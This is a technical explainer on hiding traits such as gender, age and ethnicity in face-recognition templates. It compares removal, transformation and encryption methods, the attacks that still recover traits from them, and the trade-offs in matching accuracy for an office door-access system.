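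Because such disorders are rare, false alarms would be an even bigger problem than with the minors at the sports club. If a disorder affects 1 person in 1,000, a classifier that correctly classifies 95% of people with the disorder and 95% of those without it would flag about 255 of 5,000 employees, about 250 of them wrongly.

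## Removing a trait while keeping the identity

Researchers have tried to change templates so that they still match the right person but no longer reveal a trait. The dependence argument implies that completely removing a fixed trait such as gender must make some matches fail, so the practical question is how many.

An operator could switch to a recognition network trained to ignore gender, but a new network computes different embeddings, so every employee would have to enrol again. Most researchers therefore keep the existing network and use labelled embeddings of other people to train a small program, called a transform, that changes the network's output. The operator runs each stored template through the transform, keeps the result and deletes the original. The door reader then applies the same transform to each new embedding before comparing it.

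### Dropping the numbers that predict the trait

Incremental Variable Elimination (IVE), presented in *Suppressing Gender and Age in Face Templates Using Incremental Variable Elimination* (2019), deletes the numbers in an embedding that are most useful for predicting a trait. To find them, an engineer trains many decision trees to predict the trait, for example gender. Each tree sorts the embeddings with yes-or-no tests such as "is number 17 above 0.03?". A test helps if the two groups it produces are less mixed in gender than the original group.

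A common measure of mixing is the probability that two random draws from a group differ in gender. For 50 women and 50 men it is 0.5. If a test splits them into one group of 40 women and 10 men and another of 10 women and 40 men, the probability falls to 0.32 in each group, a drop of 0.18. The importance of number 17 is the sum of these drops over all tests that use it, weighted by how many embeddings reach each test. The engineer deletes the most important numbers, trains new trees on the rest, and repeats.

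Deleting numbers from an embedding removes a trait only if the trait sits mainly in a few of them, and gender information is spread over most of the vector. Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-IVE*, found that on ArcFace embeddings, IVE did no better than deleting numbers at random. They therefore rotated the embeddings first with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the 512 numbers with 512 new ones, called components, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The first component is the sum that varies most across photographs, the second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Multi-IVE deletes the components that best predict sex, age or ethnicity, three per round.

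After the rotation, the method found the traits but also destroyed much of the information needed for matching. At the end of the procedure, the average accuracy over the three traits was 42.8%, close to the chance level of 38.9%. The equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, had risen to 34.5%. Keeping the first five components reduced the equal error rate to 13.6%, at which a door would still admit about one stranger in seven, and raised the average trait accuracy to 48.7%.

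### Erasing directions

The weights *w* of a linear gender classifier define a direction in the embedding space. To erase that direction, an engineer subtracts from each template the part that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

In the earlier example, the template *x* is (2, 1, 2) and the weights *w* are (0.5, −1, 0.5). Since *w·x* is 1 and *w·w* is 1.5, the engineer subtracts two thirds of *w* from the template and gets (1.67, 1.67, 1.67). This step makes the classifier's total zero for every template, so the classifier gives everyone a probability of 50%.

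Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the trait, removes the direction it uses from the embeddings, and repeats the process on the result. LEACE, a later method, calculates in a single step the smallest change to the embeddings that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the trait.

Neither method removes patterns that a weighted sum can't express. For example, suppose two numbers in the template have the same sign in women and opposite signs in men, and each is positive as often as negative in both groups. No weighted sum of the two separates men from women, but their product is positive for women and negative for men, and a network with hidden layers can learn that.

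Öztürk and colleagues found that LEACE stopped a linear classifier from recovering gender, but not a neural network with four hidden layers. The linear classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, about what guessing achieves, while the network's was 95.8% before the erasure and 96.0% after.

### Training against a classifier

Two other methods, SensitiveNets and PASS, train the transform so that a classifier fails to predict the trait from the transformed templates. A second training objective preserves identity, because otherwise the simplest solution would be to give everyone the same template.

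SensitiveNets pushes the opponent towards the same output for everybody. It preserves identity with a triplet loss, which compares two photographs of one person with one of somebody else and penalises the transform unless the matching pair is closer than the non-matching pair by a set margin. PASS preserves identity with an identity classifier. It uses several opponents and retrains them one at a time, because a single opponent can stop detecting a pattern it used earlier, and the transform can then bring that pattern back.

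In the published results for SensitiveNets, as listed in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021), gender accuracy fell from 97.7% to 54.6% while verification accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.8%. When Öztürk and colleagues rebuilt SensitiveNets from its description, their strongest attacker's gender accuracy never fell below 92%. They had the original code for PASS, but no setting brought its leakage to 70% or lower. Differences in the photographs and the recognition network may explain part of the discrepancy for SensitiveNets, but the original study probably also used weaker attackers.

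### Splitting the template in two

Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues (2020), in *Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement*, proposed PFRNet, which divides an embedding into an identity part of 496 numbers and a gender part of 16. Its training combines three losses:

- The first requires that a decoder can rebuild the original embedding from the two parts together, so that no information gets lost.
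- The second makes the identity parts of men and women statistically alike. It compares the average of each number for men and for women, then does the same for the squares of the numbers.
- The third pushes the gender parts of men and women apart.

The system then stores only the identity part. On photographs of celebrities outside the training data, a gender classifier's error rate rose from 1.8% to 43.5%, and the equal error rate for face matching rose from 5.9% to 8.6%.

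Two groups can have the same average and the same average square and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one number in the identity part is −1 for half the women and 1 for the other half. For men, it is 0 for three quarters, −2 for one eighth and 2 for one eighth. Both groups have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so the second loss is zero. Yet this number alone is enough to tell every woman from every man. In the tests by Öztürk and colleagues, PFRNet brought gender leakage below 92% only at settings where the true match rate was under 0.1%.

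*ASPECD* (Rot, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to traits with more than two groups. Its software replaces the trait part of each person's template with the same average values, then rebuilds a full-length template. Operators can chain one module for gender and one for ethnicity, but the order strongly affects accuracy. With ArcFace templates and a false match rate of 1 in 100, removing ethnicity and then gender raised the false non-match rate from 6.9% to 14.3%, while the reverse order raised it to about 50%.

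### Why a classifier at chance proves little

Osorio-Roig and colleagues attacked PFRNet and another method, PE-MIU, with a version of the neighbour vote. PE-MIU cuts the embedding into short blocks and stores them in random order, without deleting any of them. The matching software realigns the blocks when it compares two templates. An ordinary classifier fails because it relies on each number being in a fixed place.

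The attacker needs a stolen template, the protection software and a modest set of labelled photographs with about as many men as women. The attack has three steps:

1. Run the labelled photographs through the recognition network and the protection software.
2. Compare the stolen template with each result, using the system's own comparison method.
3. Average the ten or so highest scores for women and the ten or so highest for men, and predict the gender with the higher average.

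A door system needs protected templates to match as well as the originals, so faces with similar embeddings must stay similar after protection. The attack exploits this similarity. The strangers whose faces score highest against an employee's template usually share her gender, so an attacker can infer her gender from theirs.

Against PE-MIU, the best of four ordinary classifiers was right for 58% to 71% of the templates, depending on which photo collections supplied the training and test data. The attack averaged 89% and reached 94% in the best case. Against PFRNet, the attack averaged 80%, but ordinary classifiers had already reached between 63% and 86%, and one beat the attack in one of the four tests. PFRNet's weakness was therefore partly visible without the new attack, while PE-MIU's was not.

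A classifier can also perform at chance because the transform has adapted to it. Öztürk and colleagues built a variant of their method in which the adversarial classifier predicted gender with at most 51.8% balanced accuracy. When they froze the transform and trained a new neural network on its output, that network reached at least 62.2%.

They also show formally why success and failure are not equally informative. If *I* is the amount of information that the template holds about the trait, H(C) the uncertainty about the trait beforehand, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer, then

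$$I \;\geq\; H(C) - \text{loss}$$

With equal numbers of men and women, H(C) is 0.69 using natural logarithms. If a classifier has a loss of 0.33, the template must hold at least 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.36 nats of information about gender. A classifier that always answers "50%" has a loss of 0.69, which gives a lower bound of zero and so doesn't show whether the template holds any information about gender.

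Some methods also bring classifiers to chance by making the templates useless for recognition. At the strongest setting of one earlier method, the average similarity between two photographs was 0.995, whether they showed the same person or different people. Such templates hide gender, but they can't be used to tell people apart either. A leakage figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the true match rate at the same setting.

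Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020) set out rules for testing removal methods fairly in *Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. They assume that the attacker knows the removal method and trains on its output. Testers should try several kinds of classifier, avoid using the same person's photographs for both training and testing, and report the balanced accuracy of the most successful attacker. They should measure matching at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower, as the EU border agency Frontex recommends. Osorio-Roig and colleagues object that these rules do not consider specific attacks.

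### Keeping fewer numbers

The simplest way to reduce leakage needs no trait labels. An engineer applies PCA to the embeddings, keeps the first few components and discards the rest. Öztürk and colleagues used this as a baseline for the ArcFace network:

| Numbers kept | True match rate at 1 false match in 1,000 | Gender leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 512 (no removal) | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| 128 | 97.0% | 93.4% |
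| 42 | 92.0% | 70.7% |
| 22 | 82.3% | 58.4% |

Ethnicity leakage also fell, from 90.0% to 35.1% with 22 numbers (chance is 25%). Keeping a random selection of the original numbers worked almost as well as PCA, so how many numbers are kept seems to matter more than which ones.

A possible reason is that the gender pattern combines small contributions from many numbers, while a few dozen numbers are enough to tell most people apart. Using labels can even worsen the trade-off. Multi-IVE with 128 components left had a gender leakage of 75.2% and a true match rate of 90.2%. Keeping only the first 42 components gave lower leakage and a higher match rate.

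Truncation alone can't finish the job, however. By the time gender leakage was near chance, the true match rate was at most 5.1%.

### How TEMPER works

TEMPER, the method that Öztürk and colleagues propose, starts from a truncated template and trains it to lose the rest of the trait. The final transform is a single matrix multiplication:

$$r = \frac{Wx+b}{\|Wx+b\|}$$

Here *x* is the embedding, *r* is the new template (a vector of length one), *W* is a table of weights with one row for each number in *r*, and *b* is a list of constants. A template of 22 numbers needs only 11,286 weights and constants, so a door reader could easily compute the template.

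TEMPER initializes *W* and *b* so that the transform exactly reproduces PCA truncation, which means training starts with templates that already match people well. A simplified version of TEMPER had a true match rate of 77.4% when it started from PCA, compared with 1.7% when it started from random weights.

The entropy term works against an opponent with two parts, a linear classifier and a neural network. The opponent trains on the current templates and on stored ones from earlier steps, which makes it harder for the transform to bring back an old pattern. For each template, the opponent gives every possible value *c* of the trait a probability *q*(*c*), and the transform tries to maximise the entropy of these probabilities:

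$$H(q) = -\sum_{c} q(c)\log q(c)$$

If the opponent is 90% sure that a template belongs to a woman, the entropy of its prediction is 0.33. At 50%, the entropy peaks at 0.69. Maximizing entropy is a better goal than making the opponent wrong, because an attacker could reverse the answers of a classifier that is always wrong.

On its own, the entropy term would reward giving everybody the same template. The relational term prevents this. For each pair of photographs of the same person, it penalises any change in their similarity:

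$$L_{\text{rel}} = \text{average of } (r\cdot r' - x\cdot x')^2$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the two embeddings, and *r* and *r′* are the templates made from them. Suppose the embeddings of two photographs of an employee have a similarity of 0.70. If their templates have a similarity of 0.65, the penalty is 0.0025. If all templates became identical, the similarity would be 1 and the penalty 0.09. In one comparison, adding this penalty raised the true match rate from 70.9% to 84.0%, and gender leakage fell slightly.

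During training, a decoder also rebuilds the original embedding from the new template and a separate trait code, as in PFRNet. This contributed little, and most of the protection comes from the truncation. Truncating to 22 numbers reduced gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, and training reduced it further to 52.2%. With 256 numbers, no setting reduced leakage below 95.5%.

### TEMPER against earlier methods

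Öztürk and colleagues trained TEMPER and ten earlier methods on the same photographs, then tested each one against the four kinds of attacker they had used on unaltered embeddings. The table shows each method's highest true match rate, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, among the settings that kept gender leakage within a given limit. FaRM, originally developed for text, spreads out the templates within each gender so that the two groups overlap.

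| Method | Leakage up to 52.5% | Up to 55% | Up to 60% | Up to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 94.6% |
| IVE | – | 54.8% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| PFRNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LEACE, INLP, SensitiveNets, PASS | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that no setting reached the limit. With ethnicity leakage held near chance (at most 27.5%), TEMPER had a true match rate of 79.6%, compared with 20.8% for the best earlier method.

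The headline result depends heavily on the 52.5% cut-off. One TEMPER setting had a true match rate of 88.2% but must have just missed the cut-off, since its leakage rounds to 52.5%. The comparison also slightly favours TEMPER, because the researchers chose each method's best settings on the test photographs. This helps methods with more settings to choose from, and TEMPER had more than 30 while FaRM had 15. When leakage is near chance, TEMPER leads the next best method by about 6 percentage points for gender, which is probably too much for the choice of settings to explain entirely.

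TEMPER's protection also depends on the attacker's training data. In the main test, the attackers trained on a different photo collection from the one they attacked. When Öztürk and colleagues gave them labelled templates of other people from the same collection, gender leakage rose to 53.6% in one of the two TEMPER settings that had been near chance and stayed near chance in the other. TEMPER protected ethnicity less well. No setting stayed near chance, and leakage in one rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, which was higher than for PE-MIU, FaRM and Multi-IVE in the same test.

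The second kind of attacker resembles a vendor or an employer. A vendor could train a classifier on templates from one customer whose staff records include ethnicity, then apply it to another customer's gallery. Both customers would have the same cameras and software, so the training data would closely resemble the target gallery.

### Lost matches at the door

Without removal, the ArcFace network wrongly rejected 2.4% of genuine comparisons at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. When TEMPER reduced gender prediction to near chance, the network rejected 17.6%. If 5,000 employees each look into the camera once, wrongful rejections rise from 120 to 880. At NIST's limit of 1 false match in 10,000, the true match rate with TEMPER is 71.0%, and wrongful rejections rise from 185 to 1,450.

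Some of those 880 employees would get in on a second attempt. If attempts were independent, only about 155 would fail twice, but the actual number would be higher because someone with a poor enrolment photograph is likely to fail again. The security desk would have to deal with those who failed twice.

Matching should work better on door-camera pictures than in this test, because they are more uniform. On the easier single photographs of LFW, accuracy was 97.2% with TEMPER and 99.8% without removal. But that test uses a much looser threshold than a door does, so these figures probably understate the loss. TEMPER would harm one-to-many identification more than badge-and-face verification, because identification needs a stricter threshold and TEMPER loses matches faster as the threshold tightens.

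A company that accepts slightly more leakage will wrongly reject far fewer employees. At a leakage of 54.5%, TEMPER's true match rate was 92.1%, which would mean 395 rejections per morning in an office of 2,500 women and 2,500 men. The strongest attacker would get about 2,725 of these people's genders right, compared with 2,500 by guessing. But TEMPER protects gender only against attackers who have nothing except the templates. If the system stores each template under the employee's name, the name will usually reveal their gender.

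### Errors between groups

Removing a trait also changes who gets falsely matched. In tests by Öztürk and colleagues, the unaltered network's false match rate was 1.8 times as high for women as for men. TEMPER, at a leakage of 57.0%, reduced this ratio to 1.08. The ratio between Asian and Caucasian people fell from 5.1 to 1.6.

This is probably because the network gives high scores to strangers who share a gender or ethnic group, and removing the trait weakens that effect. At the same overall false match rate, more of the false matches would be between people from different groups. A guard may find it easier to notice that the system has mistaken a man for a woman than that it has confused two women of similar age.

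TEMPER makes wrongful admission more equal between the genders, but it increases false rejections for both, and women are still rejected more often. After removal, the false non-match rate was 7.8% for women and 4.5% for men. With 2,500 women and 2,500 men, the door would wrongly turn away about 195 women and 113 men each morning.

### What is known about age

The comparison between TEMPER and earlier methods covers only gender and ethnicity, and Öztürk and colleagues leave the removal of several traits at once to future work. The evidence on age is older and more limited. According to figures that Osorio-Roig and colleagues collected, IVE reduced the accuracy of age-group prediction from 68.7% to 50.6% in its original study and raised the equal error rate of matching from 3.1% to 3.8%. Negative face recognition, which stores features that deliberately differ from the real ones, reduced age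 accuracy from 57.4% to about 40% and raised the equal error rate from 2.0% to 3.2%.

Neither figure comes from a test with the neighbour attack. Osorio-Roig and colleagues applied that attack only to gender, but they expect it to work for age too. The matching results are equal error rates, which are a poor guide to how well matching would work at a door set to allow 1 false match in 1,000.

Melzi and colleagues tested age removal on ArcFace embeddings of 6,000 people, split evenly among three age groups (under 30, 30 to 49, and 50 or over). After Multi-IVE had deleted 300 of the 512 principal components, a small neural network still predicted the right group 61% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Deleting 400 of the 512 numbers in the original embeddings left age accuracy at about 60%, whether the numbers were selected by IVE or at random.

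These attackers were trained on data from only 4,200 people, so attackers trained on more people would probably do better. Kaushik and colleagues also found that compressed embeddings still revealed much about age, but the same people seem to appear in both their training and test data, which weakens their test.

Work on recognising people across many years comes closer to removing age itself. *Age-Invariant Face Embedding using the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) trains a recognition network with a loss that reduces the information shared between the identity embedding and a separate age embedding. If a photo collection has no age labels, an existing age estimator supplies the age embeddings. A company that adopted such a network would have to re-enrol its staff. The training relies on an adversary, so testers would need to train new attackers to measure how much age information remains.

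In principle, age at capture should be easier to remove than gender, because a person's identity does not determine it. But TEMPER would need changes to remove age. Its training groups people by trait, which assumes that each person has one value, but photographs of the same person can show different ages. Its relational term also preserves the similarity between a person's photographs. If two were taken 20 years apart, part of the difference between their embeddings is due to age, and the term would tend to preserve that part too.

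The removal methods discussed here treat traits as groups, but age is also a number. A transform that hides which of three broad age groups someone belongs to could still reveal whether a member of the youngest group is 19 or 29. To detect this, testers would have to train a regressor on the altered templates and report its mean absolute error alongside the error from guessing the same age for everyone.

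Terhörst and colleagues complained in 2020 that most studies concentrated on gender and neglected traits such as age. Newer methods added ethnicity, but no one seems to have published a test of age removal on current templates that tries to recover age with several newly trained classifiers and a nearest-neighbour vote, then reports both the error in years and the true match rate at a strict threshold. Vendors that offer to remove age from their customers' templates therefore seem to have no such test to cite.

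## Encrypting or transforming the template

An operator can try to make the whole template unreadable instead of removing one trait, either by transforming the embedding with a formula that is hard to reverse or by encrypting it. Engineers developed most of these methods to stop thieves from rebuilding faces or matching people across databases, and the methods may or may not also hide age and gender.

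### What the standard requires

The international standard for protected templates is ISO/IEC 24745, now in its second edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). It defines three properties:

- Irreversibility: nobody can use the protected template to determine any information about the biometric data behind it.
- Unlinkability: nobody can link two protected templates to each other or to the person they came from.
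- Renewability: the operator can make several unlinkable templates of the same person, and so replace one that has leaked.

Taken literally, irreversibility would rule out trait inference, because a template that reveals a person's gender reveals something about their face. Researchers usually test a narrower property. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021), in *Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios*, call a method irreversible if nobody can recover the original embedding or face image. Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2025), in *Cancelable Face Biometrics With Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement*, list trait privacy as an additional requirement that researchers have introduced.

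Suppose a vendor stores each employee's template as a code that passes all the usual tests, followed by the letter W or M. A thief who stole a woman's record could not rebuild her face from it or tell which of the 2,500 women in another gallery she is, and the company could issue her a new code. But the record would reveal her gender, and the thief would still know it after the code was replaced.

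Under the standard, an encrypted template that a system has to decrypt before comparing also does not count as a "pseudonymous identifier", the standard's term for the protected code that represents a person. A server that searches a gallery this way needs the key and holds readable templates in memory during the search.

### PolyProtect

Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel's method, PolyProtect, turns each group of *m* neighbouring numbers in an embedding into a single number:

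$$p = c_1v_1^{e_1}+c_2v_2^{e_2}+\dots+c_mv_m^{e_m}$$

Here the *v*'s are numbers from the embedding, and the *c*'s and *e*'s are coefficients and exponents that differ from person to person. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel used groups of five embedding numbers, with whole-number coefficients between −50 and 50 and the exponents 1 to 5 in random order.

Suppose a group of three embedding values is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the coefficients are 10, −4 and 20, and the exponents are 2, 1 and 3. The result is 0.4 − 2 + 0.02 = −1.58. Someone who knows the result, the coefficients and the exponents still cannot be certain of the original values, because many other groups, such as 0, 0.395 and 0, also give −1.58.

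The groups can overlap. Without overlap, an embedding of 128 numbers shrinks to 26. With the largest overlap, each group starts one number after the previous one, and the template has 124 numbers. The longer template keeps more of the information needed for matching, but it gives an attacker 124 equations for 128 unknowns.

Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel measured PolyProtect's effect on matching using videos people had recorded on phones and laptops. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, FaceNet's true match rate was 98.9% without protection, 89.4% with PolyProtect without overlap and 99.6% with the largest overlap. Matching improved with the largest overlap because the personal coefficients push different people's templates further apart. But according to *Enhancing Privacy in Face Analytics Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Yalavarthi, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), an attacker has a 95%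 chance of reversing a single template made with that overlap.

PolyProtect suits a door where the employee first presents a badge, because the system then knows whose coefficients to use. To identify someone without a badge, the system would have to transform the new embedding separately with each of the 5,000 employees' coefficients. The server would therefore hold all the coefficients as well as the templates, and a thief could take both.

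### Negative face recognition

Terhörst, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition*, proposed storing a description of what a face is not like. A small network first expands the embedding into a longer vector. The software then sorts each number into one of a few bins and replaces that bin with a different one at random.

With three bins, an employee's vector might be (2, 1, 3, 3, 1, 2), and the system might store (1, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3). If her new vector is the same when she returns, it differs from the stored one in every position, because the system never stores a correct value. A stranger's vector, say (1, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1), matches the stored one in three of the six positions. The system therefore accepts people whose vectors differ from the stored template almost everywhere. Real vectors have to be long, because a stranger's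 short vector could differ that much by chance.

The method needs no trait labels, so it isn't limited to traits chosen in advance. It doesn't hide traits completely, because a stored 1 rules out bin 1 and leaves bins 2 and 3, and a classifier can combine thousands of such hints. On photographs taken under uncontrolled conditions, Terhörst and colleagues reduced the accuracy of trait prediction by at most 36%, with no loss in matching performance.

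Several negative templates made from the same vector are riskier than one. If one gallery holds a 1 in some position and another holds a 3, the true bin must be 2. Terhörst and colleagues therefore recommend that each database use a differently trained expansion network. The server that compares faces also receives the employee's ordinary vector every morning, so the method hides little from whoever runs that server.

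### Block shuffling

PE-MIU stores the blocks of an embedding in random order, and the protection this gives depends heavily on the block size. A 512-number embedding split into blocks of 16 numbers has 32 blocks and more than 10³⁵ possible orders. With blocks of 128 numbers, it has four blocks and only 24 orders, so an attacker could try them all.

Osorio-Roig and colleagues gave shuffled ArcFace templates to an inversion program they had trained on ordinary embeddings. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the recognition system accepted 0.1% of the faces rebuilt from templates shuffled in blocks of 16, and 19.2% with blocks of 128. When they shuffled only two of eight blocks, it accepted 89.0%. Gender classifiers trained on ordinary embeddings were right about half the time with blocks of 16 and at most 57% of the time with blocks of 128.

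These gender results make the method look safer than it is, because neither the inversion program nor the classifiers were trained on shuffled templates. The neighbour attack described in the previous section accounts for the shuffling and predicted gender far more accurately. Anyone who knows the random number generator's seed can also put the blocks back in order and recover the embedding.

### Traits in protected templates

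Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on the output of all three methods. The table shows plain accuracy for ArcFace templates, and the last row shows the accuracy of always guessing the largest group.

| Protection | CelebSet: age band | Gender | Ethnicity | Chicago: age band | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyProtect | 66.9% | 85.6% | 77.9% | 81.7% | 74.1% | 58.3% |
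| Block shuffling | 66.7% | 84.1% | 89.0% | 83.3% | 71.9% | 51.5% |
| Negative face recognition | 67.5% | 84.6% | 66.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 49.2% |
| Always naming the largest group | 59.8% | 52.5% | 79.8% | 29.6% | 51.4% | 33.0% |

All but two of the results are better than always guessing the largest group. Both exceptions are for ethnicity in CelebSet, where four fifths of the photographs show white people.

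In another table of the same paper, PolyProtect hides almost nothing. Age accuracy for protected ArcFace embeddings on CelebSet is 85.0%, compared with 87.7% for unprotected ones, and gender and ethnicity accuracy are both above 97%. Identification accuracy also differs between the two tables, at 84.4% in one and 99.4% in the other.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. In the group's 2024 study, Yalavarthi and colleagues reported the same figures to the second decimal place, including the 85.0% and the 87.7%, but for FaceNet instead of ArcFace. The 2025 paper's ArcFace figures for the Chicago database also appear in the 2024 study, as FaceNet results on a different collection, Balanced Faces in the Wild. Different networks and photo collections would not produce identical results by chance, so one of the papers probably has the wrong labels. Most likely, the 2025 paper combines older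 results with a new experiment on the three protection methods.

The results may also be inflated because the training and test data share some of the same people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. With PolyProtect, the area under the curve for age in CelebSet rose from 0.88 to 0.98, although a transformation can't add information about age to an embedding. PolyProtect uses different coefficients for each person, which makes one person's templates easier to recognise and would help a classifier that had seen the same celebrities in training.

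Melzi and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on three similar methods. They used one photograph each of 6,000 people and trained their classifiers on 70% of them, so nobody appeared in both the training and test sets. BioHashing multiplies the embedding by a table of random numbers generated from the person's key and stores only whether each result is positive or negative. MLP Hashing passes the embedding through a neural network with random weights, and IoM Hashing records which of several randomly weighted sums of the embedding's values is largest.

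| Method | Sex, keys secret | Sex, key known | Ethnicity, keys secret | Ethnicity, key known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioHashing | about 50% | 87% | about 33% | 79% |
| MLP Hashing | about 50% | 76% | about 33% | 66% |
| IoM Hashing | about 50% | 70% | about 33% | 54% |

With a different secret key for each person, the classifiers did no better than chance, which is 50% for sex and 33% for the three ethnic groups. To simulate stolen keys, Melzi and colleagues gave everybody the same key, and the traits became predictable again. An attacker who knows an employee's key could run labelled photographs of strangers through the method with that key, then train a classifier on the results to predict the employee's traits from her template.

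Melzi and colleagues did not test age, and their classifier was a single type of network trained on 4,200 people, so the 54% for IoM Hashing may reflect the limits of the attacker more than the strength of the method. Still, the results for sex and ethnicity clearly show that transformations of this kind hide these traits only while the keys stay secret.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a technique for publishing statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any one member. It adds random noise to the data, and a parameter called the privacy budget sets the amount, with a smaller budget meaning more noise. Kaushik and colleagues applied it to templates by adding a random number to each number in the embedding. The average size of the noise is

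$$\text{noise} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{budget}} = \frac{2}{0.1} = 20$$

The sensitivity of 2 is the largest possible distance between two vectors of length one. Kaushik and colleagues found that budgets of 0.1 or less gave the most protection. At a budget of 0.1, the noise scale is 2/0.1 = 20. A typical number in a 512-number vector of length one is about 0.04, so the noise is roughly 450 times as large.

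For ArcFace on CelebSet, the noise reduced the area under the curve for age to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. It also reduced identification accuracy from 99.4% to 1.3%, about the same as picking one of CelebSet's 80 people at random (1.25%). A door-access system could not use such templates. A larger budget would preserve more of the person's identity, but it would also preserve more of the traits, because this kind of noise affects every number in the template equally.

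### Comparing templates without decrypting them

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result that only the holder of the secret key can read. In a toy example, an employer wants a cloud service to compare faces without seeing the templates. The employee's template is (2, 1, 2), as in the first section, and the employer's secret key is three random numbers, 57, 83 and 20. All calculations keep only the last two digits.

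1. The employer adds the key to the template and sends the cloud the result, (59, 84, 22).
2. The next morning, the camera at the door produces the new embedding (1, 2, 2). The cloud multiplies it pairwise with the encrypted template and adds up: 59 + 168 + 44 = 271, which becomes 71.
3. The employer does the same with the key: 57 + 166 + 40 = 263, which becomes 63.
4. The employer subtracts 63 from 71 and gets 8, the same sum as for the unencrypted vectors.

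Because the key is random, the numbers 59, 84 and 22 could stand for any template, and a thief who copies them learns nothing about the employee. In this toy scheme, however, the cloud sees the new embedding and the employer has to repeat the cloud's work. Fully homomorphic encryption avoids both problems. It encrypts the two vectors and allows any number of additions and multiplications on the encrypted values.

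Cosine similarity also requires dividing by a square root, which these operations cannot do exactly. Kaushik and colleagues replaced that step with a polynomial approximation. They also compressed the embeddings from 512 numbers to 64 before encrypting them.

After compression and encryption, the area under the curve for ArcFace on CelebSet was 0.46 for age, 0.50 for gender and 0.52 for ethnicity, so the classifiers did no better than guessing. Encryption reduced identification accuracy only slightly, from 97.9% after compression alone to 97.8%.

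These results come from a weak attack, though. Kaushik and colleagues saved the encrypted templates as text and trained a standard classifier on the character codes. Such a classifier would probably also fail against an encryption scheme that a cryptographer could break. The reason to trust homomorphic encryption is the mathematical analysis behind it, and the classifier's failure adds little to that.

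### What the key holder can do

Whoever holds the secret key can decrypt the templates and apply any of the methods described earlier. The key holder can also infer traits without decrypting the templates first. Yalavarthi and colleagues found that a trait classifier trained on ordinary embeddings was equally accurate on encrypted ones. An employer with the key could therefore have the cloud service estimate every employee's age, without the service learning the ages, and then decrypt the results.

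Yalavarthi and colleagues give the decryption key to the user, which works when the user wants the result. A door-access system has to determine whether the face matched, and it can't rely on the visitor's phone for the answer. The employer or another party it trusts therefore has to hold the key, unless the designers add proof that the phone decrypted the result correctly.

The key may also leak, so both studies by this group apply PolyProtect as a second layer on top of the encryption. PolyProtect may stop a thief with the key from rebuilding a face, but it does little to protect traits. In the group's own tests, PolyProtect templates revealed age, gender and ethnicity.

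Melzi and colleagues suggest removing trait information before applying a key-based method. They ran Multi-IVE, which deletes the components that best predict a trait, before the three key-based methods. When the key was known, sex and ethnicity were harder to predict after both steps than after either one alone. Matching became less accurate as Multi-IVE deleted more components, but the key-based step did not reduce accuracy further.

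### The cost of encrypted comparison

In the implementation by Kaushik and colleagues, comparing two encrypted embeddings of 512 numbers took about 9.5 seconds. With 64 numbers it took 1.1 seconds. An employee who has already presented a badge needs only one comparison and might accept a one-second wait. But comparing her with 5,000 templates one after another would take about an hour and a half, even with 64 numbers.

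Engineers can do much better than this by packing many numbers into one encrypted block, which lets the server process them together. Adding up the numbers inside a block is harder, since the server can't pick out single entries. Yalavarthi and colleagues repeatedly fold the block in half and add the two halves. For 512 numbers this takes nine steps, while shifting the numbers one place at a time takes 511. Melzi and colleagues also cite a system that combines homomorphic encryption with a key-based transformation and runs about seven times as fast as the usual encrypted approach. The times Kaushik and colleagues measured are therefore a poor guide to how long a commercial system would take.

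### Leakage through match scores

If encryption leaves matching unchanged, the decrypted match scores are the same as they would be without encryption. The neighbour attack by Osorio-Roig and colleagues and the face reconstruction by Kim and colleagues need only these scores, not the key.

An operator can easily reduce this risk by having the system report only whether the face matched, which is all a door lock needs. If that system wrongly accepts 1 stranger in 10,000, an attacker would have to submit about 10,000 photographs of strangers to find one that it accepts as the employee. An attacker who can read decrypted scores in a log file does not need that many attempts.

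### Who can still infer traits

The table covers a thief who has copied the database without any keys but can run the recognition network and the protection software. The operator runs the door, the vendor hosts the gallery and compares the faces, and the key holder has the templates and any secret the method uses. One company may have several of these roles.

| Protection | Thief | Operator | Vendor | Key holder |
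|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes, if it can export templates | Yes | No key exists |
| Ordinary encryption | No | Only with the key | Yes, because it decrypts templates to compare them | Yes |
| PolyProtect, BioHashing and similar methods | Probably not | Only with the personal keys | Yes, if it applies the personal keys | Yes |
| Negative face recognition | Partly | Partly, if it can export templates | Yes, from each new face | No key exists |
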